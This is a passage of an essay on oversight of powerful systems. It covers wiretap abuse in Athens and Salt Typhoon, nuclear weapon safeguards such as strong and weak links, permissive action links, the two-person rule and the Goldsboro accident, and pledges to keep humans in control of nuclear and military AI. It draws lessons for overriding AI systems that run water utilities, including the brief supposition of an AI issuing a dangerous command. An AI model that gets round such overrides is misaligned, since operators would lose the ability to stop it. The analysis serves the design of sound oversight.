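On a favourable reading of this record, oversight worked. The Church Committee exposed decades of abuse, and later audits found hundreds of thousands of improper searches and helped reduce them. The improvement was slow and incomplete, and much of it came after people had lost their privacy. Still, without the logs and outside reviewers, the FBI would have had less reason to change, and nobody could have measured whether it did.

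But none of this stopped the people who tapped the Greek prime minister. They never asked for a warrant, so a stricter judge or a second approval by a minister would have made no difference. CALEA's rule that a carrier's employee must start each tap protects against an overeager police officer, but not against someone who can make the exchange act as though an employee had started the tap.

Both readings are right, because they concern different people. Courts and audits influence people who need permission and have careers to lose. A carrier needs technical security against intruders, and records kept outside the system they have entered. The law can still help by requiring these protections, as the FCC briefly tried to do. Similarly, a utility that uses AI cannot rely on a supervisor's approval to stop an attacker who can send commands without it.

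### A built-in power as a built-in weakness

Many security researchers think governments should not require the tapping function. After the Athens case, the American computer scientist Matt Blaze argued that interception interfaces built into networks become attractive targets for abuse. Spinellis, in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, reports that Steven Bellovin, another computer scientist, agreed and stressed logging and procedure. Schneier (2007), in *Story of the Greek Wiretapping Scandal*, made clear he was not surprised that someone had abused a system built for the police.

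Their argument rests on how many phones a wiretapping function has to reach. American courts authorise a little over 2,000 wiretaps a year in criminal cases, but nobody knows in advance whose phones those will be, so the function has to work on every phone. An intruder who takes it over can also tap any phone. Least privilege, which limits a function to the access it needs, offers little protection because the police may need to tap any customer.

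The researchers prefer end-to-end encryption, in which only the two people communicating hold the keys. In Athens, the network encrypted calls between each phone and the nearest base station but not inside the exchanges, where the intruders were. With end-to-end encryption, they would have heard only scrambled sound, although they could still have seen who called whom. In December 2024, after Salt Typhoon, CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which the US government's own legal wiretaps could not read.

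Police and prosecutors reply that a warrant is useless if nobody can carry it out. Congress passed CALEA because new technology threatened investigators' ability to intercept calls, even with a court's approval. Some crimes leave little other evidence, especially when the conspirators talk only by phone. Law enforcement can also argue that bad security caused Salt Typhoon. The hackers entered through known flaws, and they could have stolen call records from a network with no tapping function, since carriers keep these records for their own purposes.

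That reply is correct about how the hackers got in, but it doesn't account for what they found. Without a central system for surveillance requests, they would have found no convenient collection of those requests to copy. Patching would have made both kinds of theft less likely, but no carrier can patch every flaw before an attacker uses one.

Some researchers, including Bellovin and Blaze, have proposed that instead of using wiretaps built into the network, police with a warrant hack into a suspect's own phone. This affects one person at a time and does not alter the telephone exchange. However, it would give police a reason to keep software flaws secret, which would leave everyone else with the same phone exposed.

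Governments that keep the tapping function can at least make it harder for intruders to use. Carriers could leave it out of exchanges that cannot manage it, which would have forced the Athens intruders to write much more of their own software. Carriers could also store surveillance requests on a separate network, delete old requests, and have someone outside the company compare warrants with call records kept on other computers.

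Owners who want a remote override for an AI system have an easier choice because they know which equipment it has to control. An override for one pumping station doesn't need a connection to other stations. If someone can reach the station in time, a wall switch may be enough, and an intruder would have to go there to use it.

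## Nuclear weapons, their locks and their chain of command

Governments put more controls on nuclear weapons than on any other power they hold. Engineers build barriers into each warhead, commanders keep unlocking codes away from the weapons, and launch crews work in pairs. Laws and treaties add further limits. Nuclear weapons need these controls because, like the equipment in a waterworks, they must work whenever people need them but must never do something dangerous that nobody ordered.

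Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, but must never explode by accident or without authority. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma. As he explained in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), testimony to a US Senate committee, deterrence requires the weapons to work even after a devastating attack, because otherwise an enemy might hope to disable them by striking first.

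A measure that helps meet one requirement can make the other harder to meet. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies. This made a surprise attack on Washington less likely to prevent retaliation, but it made a mistaken launch more likely. Locks make a mistaken launch less likely, but a lock that jams can prevent retaliation. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which Scott Sagan, another political scientist, concluded that the military had been "asked to do the impossible".

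A water company has a milder version of the problem. Its pumps must run through a storm, and its staff must be able to stop them if an AI system gives a dangerous command.

### What each extra lock costs

Suppose a firing signal must pass through $n$ independent locks. Each lock wrongly opens with probability $p$ and jams shut with probability $q$. The two kinds of failure then have these probabilities:

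$$P(\text{all open wrongly}) = p^n \qquad P(\text{weapon fails when ordered}) = 1-(1-q)^n \approx nq$$

If $p$ and $q$ are both one in 1,000, extra locks have these effects:

| Locks | All open wrongly | Weapon fails when ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | About 2 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | About 3 in 1,000 |

Each lock makes an accident 1,000 times less likely and lowers reliability by only about 0.1 percentage points. In the late 1950s, engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the safety of American warheads, wanted to add a switch to missile warheads. The Army objected that it would make them less reliable, according to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. On figures like these, the Army was right that the switch would reduce reliability, but the reduction would have been small.

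Infrastructure owners can't add protective devices as freely as weapon designers can. A warhead is safe when it does nothing, which is almost always, but a water pump has to run every day. If each of two devices needlessly stops the pump once in ten years, the town loses the pump about once every five years. An owner who keeps adding devices will eventually make the water supply less safe.

### Barriers inside the warhead

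Crews kept the nuclear core of early American bombs separate and inserted it shortly before use, so a crash could set off the conventional explosive but not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s, designers began sealing the core inside. Sealed weapons were quicker to use and easier to maintain, and they suited missiles, since nobody can insert a core in flight. Designers then had to rely on switches to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion. Many of these switches turned on when they received 28 volts from the aircraft, and a loose wire could supply that voltage in a crash.

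In March 1968 Carl Walske, a senior defence official, set the limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation that American designers still use. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) reproduces these limits, which apply before a weapon receives the signal that prepares it for arming. In normal storage and handling, the chance may not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or plane crash, it may not exceed one in a million per accident. Weaver notes that an earlier Defense Department study had recommended a limit of one in 125 a year for atomic bombs.

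Sandia's engineers couldn't estimate such small chances for existing weapons. They burned circuit boards and switches and showed the results to visiting officials. Boards had melted and formed new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The engineers therefore designed weapons to stay safe even in accidents nobody had predicted.

In the new design, a metal barrier surrounds the parts that cause a detonation and keeps stray electricity out of the space inside, called the exclusion region. The arming signal can enter only through strong links, which are tough switches that let it through only after receiving one particular pattern. If the pattern had 24 pulses, each either long or short, there would be $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, possibilities. The warhead does not store the correct pattern, and a strong link that receives a wrong one locks permanently.

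No barrier can survive every fire, so the warhead also contains a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails at a lower temperature than the strong links. Wolfgang compares the weak link to an ice cream bar and the strong links to a steel combination lock. By the time a fire has softened the lock, the ice cream has melted and the weapon can't work.

Wolfgang's example has two strong links, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, which together meet the one-in-a-million limit. Engineers can test enough parts to confirm a failure chance of one in 1,000, but confirming one in a million directly would take far more parts than the weapons programme would ever build. Meeting the limit therefore depends on the strong links failing independently, as with the layers of protection at a chemical plant.

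### Codes, crews and civilian control

Strong links protect mainly against accidents, because anyone who knows the right pattern could send it. To prevent unauthorised use, the United States added permissive action links, coded locks that keep a weapon inert until someone enters the code. President Kennedy ordered them on 6 June 1962 in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which covered all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether meant for American or allied forces. According to the National Security Archive, officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that someone might make a "psychotic attempt" to fire one. Kennedy had halted further shipments to NATO until there was a plan for the locks.

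The locks spread unevenly. *Permissive link for Minuteman* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1963) records that in August 1963 the Pentagon was still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding whether to put them on Minuteman missiles in the United States. American missile submarines went without the locks for decades, partly because a submarine that had lost contact might never receive the code.

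The history of the Minuteman codes is disputed. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had set them all to zeros until 1977 so that a missing code could never delay a launch. He recalled that crews followed a checklist that included confirming the dials still showed zeros. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. If Blair was right, the codes protected the missiles about as well as a default password protects a pump controller, although a launch still required several people.

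Feaver's testimony explains why such a thing could happen. When commanders impose controls that make it hard for subordinates to do their jobs, the subordinates find workarounds that the commanders may not know about. Feaver calls this the "paradox of control". At the Saudi plant that the Triton attackers entered, someone had similarly left the safety controllers' keys in the position that allowed reprogramming.

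The two-person rule provides protection that a lock can't, by guarding against one disturbed or careless person. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both. Nobody may work alone on a weapon. However, two officers who receive the same false order may both obey it. The rule also doesn't apply to the president, who can order a nuclear strike alone. Officers check that the order is genuine and lawful, but they don't judge whether it is wise. Some experts want cabinet members to certify certain orders as well, but Feaver thinks this would raise constitutional questions.

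The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge of nuclear weapons, and the armed forces could obtain them only if the president directed it. This control weakened during the Cold War. Early bombs had separate cores that civilians could hold. Engineers later developed sealed weapons to improve readiness, but these had no separate core, so the change also removed a legal safeguard. By the late 1960s the military had custody of practically the whole stockpile.

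International controls depend on counting nuclear material and weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons have not diverted nuclear material to make them. But Iraq hid a weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

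### One switch at Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb broke up when it hit the ground. The other's parachute opened, and parts of its firing mechanism operated as though the crew had dropped it deliberately.

*H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) quotes a 1969 memo in which Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, reviewed the accident. One of the bomb's four safety mechanisms did not work in the air, and the breakup of the aircraft defeated two others. Jones concluded that only a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. Crews had sometimes flown with such switches already on, because of shorted wires or human error. Sandia's reports from February 1961 support Jones's judgement, according to the National Security Archive.

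A single event left only one of the four mechanisms working. A designer who assumed that each mechanism failed independently one time in 1,000 would have calculated that all four would fail together one time in a trillion.

The response was slow. Arms Control Wonk (2013) points out that B-52s kept flying with nuclear weapons around the clock for seven more years. Crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered radioactive material, and the flights ended the day after the second crash. By 1990, 22 years after Walske set the limits, only half of the American stockpile had the new safety design. Weaver attributes the early delays to overconfidence and fear that safety features would make weapons less reliable.

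The public could not judge the risk for itself. After accidents, the military publicly described a nuclear explosion as practically impossible, and Jones's memo stayed secret until the writer Eric Schlosser obtained a censored copy through a freedom of information request.

### What a record without a detonation can prove

Wolfgang counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, and none caused a nuclear detonation. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If each accident had a 2% chance of causing a detonation, the chance of none in 32 would be

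$$0.98^{32} \approx 0.52$$

A risk 20,000 times Walske's limit would therefore have produced the same record about half the time. The evidence is weaker still because several of the bombs had no core in place and could not have caused a nuclear explosion. The record makes a very high risk unlikely, but it is too weak to establish that the risk was anywhere near one in a million. The later decline in accidents doesn't prove that the new design worked, since the Air Force had also stopped the flights.

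People have also caught false warnings of attack. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air-defence headquarters showed a large Soviet missile attack because test data had entered the live system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it.

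One can read these cases as proof that the system worked or that it nearly failed, and a Hudson Institute study acknowledges that such incidents are hard to interpret. The officers in 1979 had independent instruments, so their success was partly due to good design. Petrov relied more on judgement, and his reasoning would be less safe today because a warning of five missiles might now be real. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) quotes a senior American defence official who wants "limited options" for nuclear use.

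Feaver thinks there were "far too many close calls" but still considers it foolhardy to remove people from the launch sequence, because although they introduce risks, they can also notice that something is wrong. Feaver would therefore spend money to give them more time to decide.

### The 2024 statement on human control

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). China's official summary made the same point, according to Dawn.

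The commitment is a sentence in a meeting summary. It does not define human control or provide a way to check compliance. It also covers only the final decision, which AI can influence much earlier. The commander of American nuclear forces told Congress in March 2026 that AI was now integral to the command's mission because it helped analyse vast amounts of data (Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). A president with minutes to choose from a list of options that AI drew up would still make the decision, but the best option might not be on the list.

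Kimball wants any AI that assists with early warning to stay physically disconnected from launch authority. This separation would work like a hardware interlock, but the president could still believe a false warning. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. For example, a system that compared readings from many sensors might have recognised reflected sunlight faster than Petrov could.

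The Trump administration has kept its predecessor's commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In May 2026 it promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have made similar statements. But in July the association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to apply or enforce the principle. In 2025, SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* reported that states shared no definition of human control.

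In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After they met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This covers far more decisions than the 2024 statement did, but being "involved" in a decision may mean less than controlling it. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

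Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) calls the 2024 statement helpful because it eased fears that major powers would automate launch decisions and showed that they could agree. That seems fair, since the statement makes such automation politically harder, but it doesn't let China or the United States verify what the other has built.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

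Some scholars think nuclear controls are a useful model for AI. Matthijs Maas argued in 2019, from the nuclear record, that shared norms and organised groups of experts can slow the spread of dangerous military technology. Maas also warned that complex military AI would have accidents that a promise of human control could not prevent. Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty could be no harder than verifying nuclear agreements, because advanced AI depends on large numbers of specialised chips. In September 2026, American and Chinese experts suggested controls on military AI modelled on those for nuclear weapons (*US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI*, The News International, 2026).

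Others reject the comparison. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis titled a 2023 Chatham House article *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI is less like a weapon than like electricity or the combustion engine, which have many uses.

In practice, AI differs greatly from nuclear weapons. By Kimball's figures, the five main nuclear powers together have fewer than about 2,250 strategic launchers, and satellites can help count them. Anyone who has an AI model's file can copy it in minutes. Baker's point about chips applies to training the largest models, but a small model that runs pumps needs little hardware. Governments own every warhead, while utilities buy AI from private suppliers.

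Perry World House considers AI's rapid development and private ownership real but overstated obstacles to an agreement. It argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement could stay relevant for years, and that commercial AI has partly public standards that an agreement can refer to. Utilities also adopt technology slowly. However, a warhead may stay in service for 30 years, and a safety review on that timetable would assess a hosted model that the supplier had replaced long before.

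The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI systems in infrastructure is daily use. A warhead can stay locked for its entire life and still serve its purpose, but an AI system that doses chlorine is useful only while it can act. Nuclear-style controls therefore work better on a few dangerous actions than on the whole model. They also suit the equipment around the model, such as a command checker or a key switch, which an owner can count and rarely needs to change.

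A small waterworks could borrow the two-person rule for loading a new program into a controller, since that can usually wait until a second operator arrives. It should not require two people to stop the AI, because an operator alone on the night shift may have only minutes to prevent a flood. If the owner required two keys for both jobs, someone would probably start leaving the second key in the lock.
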